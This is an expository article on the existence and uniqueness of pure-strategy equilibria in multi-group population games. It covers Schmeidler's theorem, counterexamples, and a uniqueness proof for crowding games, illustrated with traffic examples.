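# Existence and Uniqueness of Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Population Games with Several Groups

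## Writing down the game and saying what "pure" and "unique" mean

A population game models a very large number of people who each choose one of a few actions. Each person's reward depends on their own choice and on how many others choose each action. The usual example is commuters choosing a road to work, where the delay on a road depends on how many cars take it and no single car makes a noticeable difference. An equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which nobody would gain by switching.

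We can ask whether a population game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which people choose single actions rather than randomise, and whether it has only one equilibrium. Both questions are ambiguous when the population consists of several groups with different interests, because authors use "pure" in two senses and "unique" in three. A theorem that resolves one of these questions in one sense may not resolve it in another.

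### Games, best responses and mixed strategies

The vocabulary goes back to John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which described a game by a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player (the "pure strategies"), and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of choices. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player plays a best response to the others.

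Some games have no equilibrium in single actions. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto contain a small one, in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 1's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

At (T, L), player 2 would rather play R and get 4. At (T, R), player 1 would rather play B and get 2. At (B, R), player 2 prefers L, and at (B, L), player 1 prefers T, which leads back to (T, L).

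Nash addressed this by allowing mixed strategies, which are lists of probabilities with which a player uses each action. Suppose player 1 plays T with probability 1/5 and player 2 plays L with probability 2/3. Then L and R both give player 2 an average payoff of 4/5, and T and B both give player 1 an average payoff of 2/3, so neither can do better by changing. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. He also showed that at an equilibrium, any action a player uses with positive probability must be a best response, a test that carries over almost unchanged to population games. It holds because the payoff to a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs to its actions, so any weight on an inferior action lowers the average.

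### A mixture as a division of a crowd

People rarely randomize with odds of 1 to 4 before they act, and they would have little reason to. At a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between the actions in the mixture, so any other odds would do as well. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize, Harsanyi remarks that having so many equally good replies makes mixed equilibria potentially unstable.

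Nash gave a second reading in his 1950 doctoral thesis and never published it elsewhere. He imagined a population of people for each position in the game, with chance repeatedly picking one person from each population to play. The participants need not know the structure of the game or reason about it. They "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies", and so come to use only actions that do best against the current frequencies. The frequencies then satisfy the condition for a mixed equilibrium. On this "mass-action" reading, one fifth of the people who take player 1's seat play T, the other four fifths play B, and no one randomises. Osborne's textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004) treats the two readings as equivalent steady states, in which either a fraction p of a population always chooses an action or every member chooses it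 with probability p.

The theory of population games starts from the mass-action reading. In *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, Milchtaich (2000) uses "mixed strategy" to mean the distribution of actions among the many identical people represented by one "representative player", and warns that it does not mean a lottery over actions. So "group 1 plays A with weight 0.8" means that 80% of its members play A, each with certainty.

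### The population game

Nash's populations met only through random pairings, one person per seat. Population games drop that restriction and let payoffs depend on the crowd in any continuous way, including on what members of one's own group do. The standard formulation, which Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, use and which recent work repeats almost unchanged, has these parts:

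- A finite number of groups. Group k has a mass m_k > 0, its size as a share of the population (the masses add up to 1 here, for convenience). All its members have the same actions and the same payoff function.
- For each group, a finite set of actions.
- The state x, a list of numbers x_ki, where x_ki is the mass of group k that plays action i. The entries are never negative, and those of group k add up to m_k.
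- A payoff F_ki(x) for every group and action, which varies continuously with the state: a small shift in the crowd moves payoffs only a little.

Requiring members of a group to be identical is a limitation. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, names it as one of the differences between this literature and older work on large games, where every player may have different payoffs. But it reduces the state to a short list of numbers, even when the game has millions of players.

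Each person in a population game has zero weight, so one person's switch does not change the state x, and the person compares F_ki(x) with F_kj(x) at the same x. In a finite game, by contrast, a driver considering another road has to account for adding one more car to it. It also does not matter who the others are individually. Carmona and Podczeck, in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, call a game "anonymous" if a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and on the distribution of everyone else's actions.

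Often the payoffs depend on the state only through the aggregate, which is the total mass playing each action, summed over the groups. Many states can have the same aggregate. Traffic delay, for example, depends on the number of cars and not on whether commuters or tourists drive them, although the two groups may mind the delay differently. In *Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026), each type of player has its own payoff function, which depends only on the player's own action and the aggregate.

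A state x is a Nash equilibrium if every action in use is a best one for the group that uses it:

if x_ki > 0, then F_ki(x) ≥ F_kj(x) for every action j open to group k.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also write the condition as a single inequality:

(y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every state y.

The dot stands for the sum, over all groups and actions, of the change in mass, y_ki − x_ki, times the payoff F_ki(x). The inequality holds when no movement of people between actions within their groups, from x to any y, would raise the total payoff if all payoffs stayed at their levels at x.

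The two forms are equivalent. If every action in use is a best one, then with payoffs held fixed at F(x), each group already earns its mass times the highest payoff available to it, so no reallocation can earn more. Conversely, suppose some members of group k use action i although action j has a higher payoff. Let y differ from x only by moving a small mass ε of them from i to j. Then (y − x)·F(x) equals ε(F_kj(x) − F_ki(x)), which is positive, so the inequality fails.

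The inequality holds payoffs fixed, but they would change if many people moved, so it does not mean that an equilibrium maximises anyone's welfare. It is useful in proofs because, given two supposed equilibria, one can substitute the first for x and the second for y, then swap them and compare the results.

### Two senses of "pure", and "strict"

An equilibrium is individually pure if every person plays one action for certain. It is group-pure if all members of each group play the same action. An individually pure equilibrium need not be group-pure, because a group can be split, meaning that its members divide between two or more actions.

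A population game has an individually pure equilibrium whenever it has an equilibrium, because we can assign the members of each group to actions in the equilibrium proportions. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, proved existence for a continuum of players under a restriction on payoffs. Group purity is a much stronger property, and many games have no group-pure equilibrium.

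Papers seldom state which sense of "pure" they use. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, call a state pure when each group puts all its mass on one action, which is group purity. Milchtaich's "equilibrium in pure strategies" can mean either, since it is defined as an equilibrium in which almost every representative player puts full weight on one action. This is group purity if each representative player stands for a whole group of positive mass, and individual purity if the representative players form a continuum of weightless individuals. Milchtaich's existence theorem guarantees such an equilibrium only in the second case, so it does not guarantee a group-pure equilibrium in a game with a few large groups.

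In a strict equilibrium, everyone would lose by switching actions. Every strict equilibrium is group-pure, because if two members of a group played different actions in equilibrium, both actions would be best for that group and so give the same payoff, and either member could switch without losing. A group-pure equilibrium need not be strict, because a whole group may play A even though B would give its members the same payoff.

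### Three senses of "unique"

A theorem that a game has a unique equilibrium can mean three things. The weakest is that the aggregate is unique, so every equilibrium has the same total on each action. A stronger meaning is that the state is unique, so the division of each group among the actions is also the same in every equilibrium. The strongest is that the assignment is unique, so each individual takes the same action in every equilibrium. A unique assignment implies a unique state, and a unique state implies a unique aggregate, but neither converse holds.

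Vyas and colleagues define the state and the aggregate separately. An equilibrium is a state, meaning a list of distributions, one for each type of player, and an equilibrium aggregate is any total that such a list can produce. A road engineer who wants to know how much traffic to expect needs only the aggregate, but finding out which neighbourhood does the driving requires the state. Where payoffs depend only on the aggregate, a unique aggregate determines what the members of every group earn, even if many states produce it.

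The assignment is usually not unique, and most authors set this kind of uniqueness aside by convention. Milchtaich gives an extreme example of a finite game with as many players as actions and crowding so severe that nobody wants to share an action. Every way of giving each player a separate action is then an equilibrium, so five players already have 120 equilibria. When comparing larger versions of the same game, in which many small copies replace each original player, Milchtaich counts two equilibria as one if the same number of copies of each original player choose each action, regardless of which copies they are. If a group is split between actions, the assignment cannot be unique, because a member who plays A can swap with one who plays B without changing the state. The assignment is therefore unique only when the state is unique and group-pure, ignoring individuals whose total mass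 is zero.

### Two groups and one crowded action

A game with two groups and two actions is enough to pull these notions apart. Each group has mass 1/2. Action B pays 0 to everybody. Action A pays a member of group k the amount

h_k + J·a,

where a is the share of the whole population playing A. To have something in mind, let A be driving into town and B staying at home. Then h_k is what the trip is worth to group k on empty roads, and J is the effect of other people's driving on it. Take J = −1, which is crowding: every extra driver makes the trip worse. (With J = +1 the trip would get better as more people made it, and equilibria with quite different aggregates could then exist side by side.)

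With J = −1, the trip is worth h_k − a to members of group k. They prefer to drive when a is below the cut-off h_k, prefer to stay at home when a is above it, and are indifferent when a equals h_k.

Let h = (0.8, 0.2). If a were below 0.5, some members of group 1 would be at home even though driving would give them a payoff above 0.3. If a were above 0.5, some members of group 2 would be driving for a payoff below −0.3. Neither can happen in equilibrium, so a = 0.5. Driving then gives group 1 a payoff of 0.3 and group 2 a payoff of −0.3, so all of group 1 drives and all of group 2 stays home.

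This equilibrium is group-pure and strict, and it is unique in all three senses. We can check that it is an equilibrium using the inequality form. If masses y_1 of group 1 and y_2 of group 2 drive under y, then (y − x)·F(x) = 0.3(y_1 − 0.5) − 0.3·y_2. Since y_1 cannot exceed 0.5 and y_2 cannot be negative, this is never positive, and it is zero only when y = x.

When **h = (0.4, 0.2)**, a must be 0.4 in equilibrium. If a were lower, all of group 1 would want to drive, which would push a to at least 0.5. If a were higher, nobody would want to drive and a would be 0. Group 2 stays at home because its cut-off is 0.2, so all the drivers come from group 1. They make up 0.4 of the group's mass of 0.5, so 80% of group 1 drives.

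The aggregate and the state are both unique, but group 1 is split, so the equilibrium is individually pure without being group-pure. The game does not determine which 80% of group 1 drives. The equilibrium is also not strict, since everyone in group 1 gets 0 either way. The product (y − x)·F(x) equals −0.2·y_2, which is zero for any state y that keeps group 2 at home, whatever group 1 does. All those states do equally well when payoffs are held fixed at F(x), but only the one with 80% of group 1 driving generates those payoffs.

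Sun and Guo test whether an equilibrium is robust to error by holding the predicted state fixed, evaluating payoffs at slightly different states, and checking whether each group's predicted behaviour is still a best response. The equilibrium with h = (0.8, 0.2) passes because the predicted behaviour stays optimal for any value of a between 0.2 and 0.8. The equilibrium with h = (0.4, 0.2) fails. If the true share of drivers were 0.41, all of group 1 should stay at home, and if it were 0.39, all of group 1 should drive. Sun and Guo prove that in games with linear payoffs, barring special coincidences, only strict group-pure equilibria pass. The test is severe, though, because it ignores how people react. In this game extra drivers make driving less attractive, which pushes the share back towards 0.4. The failure is therefore a warning about forecasts based on imperfect data, but no reason to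 think that people would drift away from the equilibrium.

When h = (0.5, 0.5), everybody wants to drive if a < 0.5 and nobody does if a > 0.5, so a = 0.5 in equilibrium, as before. Both groups are then indifferent, so any state in which half the population drives is an equilibrium. If a mass y_1 of group 1 drives, with y_1 anywhere from 0 to 0.5, then a mass 0.5 − y_1 of group 2 must drive as well. The aggregate is unique, but there are infinitely many equilibrium states. Two of them are group-pure, one with only group 1 driving and one with only group 2, and neither is strict. Everyone's payoff is 0 in every equilibrium.

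The multiplicity disappears when the two groups value the trip slightly differently. With h = (0.51, 0.49), the reasoning used for (0.8, 0.2) applies again, and the only equilibrium has all of group 1 driving and all of group 2 at home. With h = (0.49, 0.51), the groups swap roles. Changing each group's trip value by 0.02 therefore changes which group drives but leaves total traffic the same. The multiplicity also depends on how the modeller drew the groups. When the two groups have identical payoffs, they can be modelled as a single group of mass 1, and that game has a unique equilibrium state, in which half the group drives.

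## Proving that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a coin from player 2 if the sides match and loses one if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would do better by showing the other side.

Now replace each player with a group of mass 1/2, and pair every member of one group with a random member of the other. Let p be the proportion of group 1 that shows heads and q the proportion of group 2. On average, a member of group 1 earns 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, while a member of group 2 earns 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. When p = q = 1/2, all four payoffs are zero and nobody gains by switching. Each member plays a pure strategy in this equilibrium, although both groups are split between heads and tails. The general existence proof relies on the fact that a group,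 unlike a single player, can divide between two actions without randomising.

### Schmeidler's theorem and its proof

Schmeidler proved two existence results for a continuum of weightless players who choose among finitely many actions. In the first, a player's payoff may depend, continuously in a suitable sense, on the whole assignment of actions to players. An equilibrium then exists, but players may have to randomise. In the second, the payoff depends only on the player's own action and, continuously, on the aggregate. An individually pure equilibrium then exists, even if no two players have the same payoff function.

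The proof now in common use is simpler than the original. Kali Rath published it in 1992 in *Economic Theory*, and Milchtaich gives a version only a few lines long, drawing on Rath and a 1984 paper by Andreu Mas-Colell. The proof works with the aggregate alone. Suppose everybody expects the aggregate p and picks a best action against it. Some people may be indifferent between several actions, so best responses can produce a set of aggregates, Γ(p). If p belongs to Γ(p), people who expect p can produce it by responding optimally, so p is an equilibrium aggregate.

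The driving game with h = (0.4, 0.2) and J = −1 illustrates the map. Members of group 1 want to drive when fewer than 40% of the population do, and members of group 2 when fewer than 20% do.

| Expected share of drivers, a | Shares that best responses can produce, Γ(a) |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1 |
| exactly 0.2 | anything from 0.5 to 1 |
| between 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.5 |
| exactly 0.4 | anything from 0 to 0.5 |
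| above 0.4 | 0 |

Only a = 0.4 lies in its own set, which agrees with the equilibrium found earlier.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point in general. It applies to a closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space (a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The aggregates form such a set, since each is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The theorem also requires that Γ(p) is never empty, that the map Γ has a closed graph, and that every Γ(p) is convex.

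**Γ(p) is never empty.** With finitely many actions, everybody has at least one best action. The assignment of actions to people must also be regular enough for the mass on each action to be well defined. Milchtaich ensures this by putting the actions in a fixed order and assigning everybody the first of their best actions.

**The graph is closed.** If a sequence of expected aggregates approaches p, and aggregates that best responses to them can produce approach q, then q must belong to Γ(p). With finitely many groups, this follows from continuity. If action i is worse than some other action for group k at p, it is also worse at all aggregates close to p, so from some point in the sequence onwards nobody in group k uses it. Any limit of the group's behaviour therefore contains only actions that are best at p. If everybody has a different payoff function, there may be no single point in the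 sequence by which all of them have dropped their inferior actions. Milchtaich handles this case with a several-dimensional version of Fatou's lemma, a theorem about limits of averages, which Schmeidler proved in 1970. In the table, the intervals at 0.2 and 0.4 close the graph by joining the flat pieces on either side.

**Γ(p) is convex.** This step needs the continuum of players. It is easy with finitely many groups, because the members of a group share the same best actions and can divide among them in any proportions. At a = 0.4, group 1 can supply any share of drivers from 0 to 0.5. If the whole group had to move together, it could supply only 0 or 0.5, so it could not supply 0.4 and there would be no equilibrium. Splitting the group into two drivers of mass 0.25 each would add only the share 0.25. Any finite number of players leaves gaps like these, and a later section discusses how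 much they matter.

Lyapunov's theorem covers the case where payoff functions differ from person to person, so there may be no identical people to divide. Suppose we assign to every set of people a finite list of numbers, each measuring the mass of some part of that set. If no individual has positive mass, the lists for all possible sets form a convex set.

To apply the theorem, let f and g be two assignments of best actions against p, with aggregates q and r. For any set C of people, list the mass in C that plays each action under f, followed by the mass in C that plays each action under g. With n actions, the list has 2n numbers. It is all zeros for the empty set, and q followed by r for the whole population. By Lyapunov's theorem, some set C has the list 0.3q followed by 0.3r. Let the people in C follow f and everybody else follow g. The people in C contribute 0.3q to the aggregate and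 the others contribute r − 0.3r, so the total is 0.3q + 0.7r. Everybody still plays one best action for certain. The same construction works for any other percentage, so Γ(p) contains the whole line segment between q and r.

By Kakutani's theorem, some aggregate p\* belongs to Γ(p\*). By the definition of Γ, some assignment of best actions against p\* produces p\*, and that assignment is an individually pure equilibrium.

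This version of the theorem doesn't cover matching pennies, because the payoff to a member of group 1 depends on how many people in group 2 show heads, which can't be determined from the total number of heads in the population. The same proof works if the map acts on states instead of aggregates. With K groups and n actions, a state is still a finite list of K·n numbers, and each step can be carried out group by group. So every population game with finitely many groups, finitely many actions and continuous payoffs has an individually pure equilibrium.

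Schmeidler also recovered Nash's theorem this way. He replaced each player in a finite n-player game with an interval of weightless people, of length 1/n, who all have that player's payoffs. An individually pure equilibrium of the large game gives a mixed equilibrium of the finite one, in which each player chooses an action with probability equal to the proportion of their interval that chooses it. Matching pennies is an example with n = 2.

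### Counting types instead of people

Mas-Colell's 1984 paper, *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, removed individual players from the description of a game. A type is a payoff function, and a game is a distribution of types across the population. An equilibrium distribution is a joint distribution of types and actions that contains each type in the proportion the game specifies. It must also put all its mass on pairs in which the action is a best response for the type, given the aggregate that the distribution implies.

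Existence is easier to prove for an equilibrium distribution, which specifies how many people of each type play each action but not who they are. A joint distribution can divide a type between two best actions in any proportions, so convexity holds automatically and the proof does not need Lyapunov's theorem. Mas-Colell's result therefore covers compact action sets, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, as well as finite ones.

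Glycopantis (2014) reviews earlier comparisons in *Nash Equilibria in Large Games* and notes that the two formulations lead to essentially the same equilibria when action sets are finite. Glycopantis still regards Schmeidler's formulation as more fundamental because it can express payoffs that depend on which individuals do what.

Zusai (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations*, combines features of both approaches. There are finitely many actions and possibly infinitely many types, and a person's payoff may depend on the full joint distribution of types and actions. One of the examples has people spread over locations, where each interacts more with those nearby. Zusai proves that an equilibrium distribution exists under three conditions:

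- Each type's payoffs change at a bounded rate as the distribution changes, and the average of these bounds across types is finite.
- A small enough change in the distribution moves the payoffs of almost all types by less than any chosen amount. This property is called equicontinuity. Continuity for each type separately is weaker, because some types might then react far more sharply than others.
- Payoffs may be unbounded across types, but the part above some bound must be small on average.

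The last condition holds whenever the average absolute payoff across types is finite. It therefore allows personal tastes that follow the double-exponential distribution, as in the widely used logit model of choice. The set of joint distributions is infinite-dimensional when there are infinitely many types, so Zusai uses Glicksberg's theorem, which extends Kakutani's to such sets.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose type θ gets a payoff of θ·a from driving and 0 from staying at home, and θ takes arbitrarily large positive values in the population. If a rises by 0.01, type θ's payoff from driving rises by 0.01·θ, which exceeds any fixed limit for large enough θ, so equicontinuity fails. Schmeidler's second theorem still applies, because there are two actions and payoffs depend only on the aggregate. Zusai's result is useful mainly for games in which payoffs depend on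 more than the aggregate.

### A continuum of actions

Lyapunov's theorem concerns finite lists of numbers. If people choose from a continuum of actions, such as any departure time between six and nine in the morning, the aggregate is a distribution over an interval, which no finite list can describe. *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum of Players* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1997) settled a question that had been open since Schmeidler's paper, using counterexamples to show that the restrictions on the size of the action set cannot be relaxed.

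Payoffs can allow a distribution of actions that no assignment of actions to people produces. For example, suppose a population is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Person t chooses an action a between −1 and 1 and loses the distance between t and |a|, so t has exactly two best actions, t and −t. These payoffs allow actions to be spread evenly from −1 to 1, which would require half the people near each t to choose the positive action. No assignment produces this distribution. If one did, let D be the set of people who choose t rather than −t. The mass on the actions in D equals the mass of D, but an even spread over an interval twice as long would put only half as much there. So D must have mass zero. By the same argument, the people who choose −t must have mass zero, which is impossible because everybody chooses one or the other.

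Every assignment of t or −t is still an equilibrium of this game. Adding a small payoff term that is zero when the aggregate is the even spread, and breaks the ties otherwise, removes these equilibria. If the aggregate is at distance d from the even spread, the term favours the plus sign for people in alternate bands of width d/2 and the minus sign for people in the others. Almost everybody then has a single best action, and because the bands are narrow, these actions produce an aggregate at most d/2 from the even spread. An equilibrium aggregate would therefore have to be the even spread, which no assignment produces, so the game has no individually pure equilibrium.

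It does have an equilibrium in which everybody plays t or −t with probability 1/2 each. *A Unifying Closed Graph Property for Equilibria in Large Games* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2020) proves that a randomised equilibrium exists in every large game with a compact action set and continuous payoffs. The proof obtains it as a limit of equilibria of games with more and more players.

A countable action set is enough to restore pure equilibria. So is restricting what people respond to. According to *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025), Rath's proof extends to compact action sets in finite-dimensional space if a person's payoff depends only on their own action and the average action. The average is a finite list of numbers, so Lyapunov's theorem applies again.

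For population games with groups, the more relevant remedy is to assume finitely many payoff functions, because the counterexample needs infinitely many. If all members of a group have the same payoffs, they also have the same set of best actions, and a continuum of people can reproduce any distribution over that set by dividing in the right proportions. An individually pure equilibrium therefore exists if there are finitely many groups of identical people, the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, even when the actions form a continuum.

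The last remedy changes the population. Khan and Sun (1996), in *Non-Atomic Games on Loeb Spaces*, showed that existence is restored if the players form a hyperfinite Loeb space, a kind of continuum with many more measurable sets than the ordinary interval. Later work found that a weaker condition is enough. Suppose that each person has two coordinates, t and s, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that payoffs depend only on t. Then everybody with s below 1/2 can choose t and everybody else can choose −t, which produces the even spread that was impossible before. This works because each value of t now belongs to many people instead of one.

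The general condition, nowhere equivalence, requires that people within every set of positive mass can be distinguished by more than the characteristics on which payoffs depend. *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* (2013) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for pure equilibria to exist in games with any given uncountable compact action set.

### Payoffs that depend on who does what

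Schmeidler's 1973 paper also contains a game with only two actions and no individually pure equilibrium. Glycopantis examines this game in detail. The players again form the interval from 0 to 1, and each chooses +1 or −1. Let I(t) be the mass of players before t who choose +1, minus the mass of those who choose −1. Player t's payoff from action a is |a − I(t)|, so each player prefers the action chosen by the smaller mass of players before them.

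No assignment is an equilibrium. Suppose some assignment is. The balance starts at I(0) = 0 and changes continuously with t. If it were positive at some t, everybody between the last point before t where it was zero and t itself would face a positive balance and so play −1. The balance at t would then be negative, a contradiction. The same reasoning with the signs reversed shows that the balance cannot be negative. It must therefore be zero everywhere, which would require +1 and −1 to cancel out in every stretch of players, however short. No measurable assignment does this, for the same reason that no assignment produced the even spread.

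Payoffs here are continuous and there are only two actions, so the failure comes from how payoffs depend on other players' choices. Glycopantis compares an assignment in which the first half of the players choose +1 and the second half −1 with its mirror image. The aggregate is the same in both, but the player in the middle faces a balance of +1/2 in the first and −1/2 in the second, so a map on aggregates cannot represent this game. Glycopantis also divides the interval into finitely many players and finds an equilibrium for each division. With equal steps, the players alternate between +1 and −1. As the steps shrink, the alternation becomes faster and does not converge to any assignment for the continuum.

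A pure equilibrium still exists when payoffs depend on who does what through finitely many groups, as in matching pennies. In Schmeidler's game every position on the line matters separately, so the state is no longer a finite list. Giving each person an extra coordinate makes a pure equilibrium possible, since half the people at every t can choose +1, which makes the balance zero throughout. Otsuka (2025) proves a more general result in *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation*. Under nowhere equivalence, large games with a compact action set have a pure equilibrium even if payoffs depend on the joint distribution of agents and actions.

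### Discontinuous payoffs

A game whose payoffs jump can have no equilibrium, even with one group and two actions. Suppose driving is worth 1 and staying at home 0, and the city charges every driver a toll of 2 whenever more than half the population drives. Everybody wants to drive when at most half the population does, and nobody wants to when more than half does, so no share of drivers is an equilibrium. Randomising does not help, because payoffs depend only on the share.

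The proof fails because the graph of Γ is not closed. Γ(a) is 1 for a ≤ 0.5 and 0 for a > 0.5, so the graph approaches the point (0.5, 0) without containing it. If the toll instead rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the share of drivers goes from 0.49 to 0.51, payoffs are continuous and half the population drives in equilibrium.

Similar failures occur with finitely many players and infinitely many actions. In Abraham Wald's largest-integer game, two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Against any ordinary probability distribution over the whole numbers, the opponent can name a number large enough to win with probability close to 1, so no ordinary pair of mixed strategies is even close to an equilibrium. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use finitely additive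 mixed strategies. Under such a strategy, the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events occurs is still the sum of their probabilities, but this need not hold for infinitely many events. A player can then exceed any given number with probability 1, which is impossible under an ordinary distribution. The theorem requires neither continuity nor compactness, but it concerns mixed strategies, so it does not supply the individually pure equilibrium that the toll game lacks.

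### Split groups and multiple equilibria

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not determine how groups behave there. In matching pennies, both groups split between strategies at the only equilibrium. The method cannot exclude such splits because its convexity step relies on indifferent people being free to choose different strategies. A proof of group purity has to rule out indifference at the equilibrium, which continuity alone does not do.

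There may also be several fixed points. An example is the driving game with conformity, in which driving now pays a − 0.5 to everybody and staying at home still pays 0. Nobody wants to drive if a is below 0.5, everybody does if it is above, and at a = 0.5 best responses can produce any share, so the shares 0, 0.5 and 1 are all equilibria. With conformity, one can prove existence without Kakutani's theorem by following best responses upwards or downwards in an ordered set of states. This method is also useful for studying uniqueness.

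A unique fixed point establishes only that the aggregate is unique. Watanabe's (1998) *無限人非協力ゲームの均衡点の唯一性* (on the uniqueness of equilibrium in games with infinitely many players) proves that the assignment is then also unique, apart from a set of people of mass zero, if ties are negligible. Ties are negligible if, at every possible aggregate and for every pair of actions, the people who are indifferent between the two have mass zero.

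A game with finitely many groups violates this condition if one whole group is indifferent at some aggregate. In the driving game with h = (0.4, 0.2), group 2 is indifferent at a = 0.2, although this aggregate never occurs in equilibrium. The equilibrium state is still unique, so the condition is stronger than uniqueness requires.

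## Proving uniqueness when each action pays less as more people choose it

Kakutani's theorem allows several equilibria, but if every action pays less as more people choose it, the total share of people choosing each action is the same in every equilibrium. We could see this directly in the driving game with J = −1, because the share of drivers was the only unknown. It is less obvious with more actions. People who leave one action must move to another, so several payoffs change at once, and groups that react differently to crowds may disagree about which actions have got worse.

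### Large crowding games

In Milchtaich's large crowding games, everyone chooses from the same finite set of actions. Group k's payoff from action j depends only on the share a_j of the population that plays j, and is a continuous and strictly decreasing function g_kj(a_j) of that share.

Beyond that, the functions can take any form. Crowding can affect some groups more than others, and its effect on a group can vary by action. In an ecological application, the groups are animal species and the actions are habitats. The payoff is the food an individual finds, which falls with the number of competitors in the habitat, at a rate that can differ for each species and habitat.

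### Why the aggregate and the payoffs are unique

Suppose a game of this kind has two equilibria, x and y. Let a_j and b_j be the shares of the population that choose action j in x and y, and let u_k and v_k be group k's payoffs in x and y. Call action j "busier" if more people choose it in x than in y (a_j > b_j). Call group k a "loser" if it does worse in x than in y (u_k < v_k).

**In x, only losers play busier actions.** Take a group that is not a loser, and a busier action j. Then

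u_k ≥ v_k ≥ g_kj(b_j) > g_kj(a_j).

The first inequality holds because the group is not a loser. The second holds because y is an equilibrium, so no action gives the group a payoff above v_k in y. The third holds because j is more crowded in x than in y. The group's payoff in x is therefore higher than the payoff from j, so none of its members plays j in x.

**In y, losers play only busier actions.** Take a loser, and an action j that is not busier, so that a_j ≤ b_j. Then

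v_k > u_k ≥ g_kj(a_j) ≥ g_kj(b_j).

In y the group earns more than j would pay, so again none of its members plays j.

Let M be the total mass of the losers. In x, only losers play the busier actions, so these actions hold at most M. In y, all the losers play them, so they hold at least M. But if there are any busier actions, they hold more people in x than in y by definition. This is a contradiction, so no action is busier, which means a_j ≤ b_j for every action j. Since both lists of shares add up to 1, they are equal.

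Everyone's payoff is then unique too, because payoffs here depend only on the aggregate.

We never had to compare one group's payoffs with another's, which is why the groups can react so differently. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, give an example of what this buys. Two groups of mass 1 each choose among three actions, and a_j is now the number of people on action j:

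| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −a_1 | −2 |
| Action 2 | −1 | −a_2 |
| Action 3 | −2 | −1 |

Group 1 never plays action 3, and group 2 never plays action 1, so only group 1 can play action 1. The payoff of action 1 is more than −1 unless all of group 1 plays it, so all of group 1 does. By the same reasoning, all of group 2 plays action 2, and this is the only equilibrium. Cianfanelli and Como show that the game has no potential and is not monotone, even with different weights on the groups, so neither method of the next section would prove uniqueness here. Some payoffs in the table are constant, which a large crowding game does not allow. Subtracting 0.001·a_j from each constant payoff turns the game into a large crowding game, and the other two methods still fail.

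Strictness matters in general. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, points out that people who are indifferent to congestion can choose arbitrarily among equally good routes, and that their choices may affect others. Suppose two parallel roads lead to town. Group 1, with mass 0.8, does not mind traffic, and each member gets 0 on either road. Group 2 has mass 0.2, and each member gets minus the share of the population on their road. In one equilibrium, all of group 1 takes the northern road, and all of group 2 takes the southern one and gets −0.2. In another, group 1 divides evenly, so group 2 does too and gets −0.5.

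### Unequal reactions and unequal contributions

Let two groups, each of mass 1/2, choose between driving (A) and staying at home (B). The payoff from B is 0. The payoff from A is 0.6 − a for group 1 and 0.9 − 3a for group 2, where a is the share of the population that drives. Group 2 values driving on empty roads more than group 1 does, but traffic reduces its payoff three times as fast. Once more than 15% of the population drives, group 1 has a higher payoff from driving than group 2 does.

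Group 1 wants to drive when a is below 0.6, and group 2 when a is below 0.3.

- If a were below 0.3, everybody would drive, and a would be 1.
- If a were exactly 0.3, all of group 1 would drive, and a would be at least 0.5.
- If a were 0.6 or more, group 2 would stay at home, so a could be at most 0.5.

That leaves values of a between 0.3 and 0.6, at which all of group 1 drives and all of group 2 stays at home, so a = 0.5. Group 1 gets 0.1 from driving, and group 2 would get −0.6. The equilibrium is strict and group-pure, and group 2 stays at home even though it would gain more than group 1 from driving on an empty road.

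Here B pays the same however many people choose it, but with two actions one falling payoff is enough. Group k's choice depends only on its gain from choosing A over B, d_k(a) = g_kA(a) − g_kB(1 − a), where a is the share of people on A. This gain falls strictly in a if one payoff falls strictly as more people choose that action and the other does not rise. Suppose there were two equilibria with shares a > a′ on A. Any group with members on A at a has d_k(a) ≥ 0, so d_k(a′) > 0, and the whole group plays A at a′. The share on A at a′ is then at least a, which is a contradiction. With three actions, one falling payoff is not enough, because if only A's payoff falls and B and C always pay 0, the people who do not choose A can divide between B and C in any way without leaving equilibrium.

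In all these games each unit of mass adds equally to the crowd. Milchtaich notes that mass can measure people's contributions to the crowd instead of their number, but a bus that counts as two cars on one road must then count as two on every road. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (Dupont, Petit and Séguret, 2026) allows more varied contributions. Its application is electric vehicle charging, where drivers with different energy needs add different amounts to the congestion at a station. A person's cost of using a resource is a personal constant plus an interaction cost, which is the same for all users of the resource and depends on several totals, such as the number of vehicles and the energy they demand. The equilibrium is unique, apart from the choices of a set of people of mass zero, if interaction costs never fall when one of these totals rises and ties are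 negligible.

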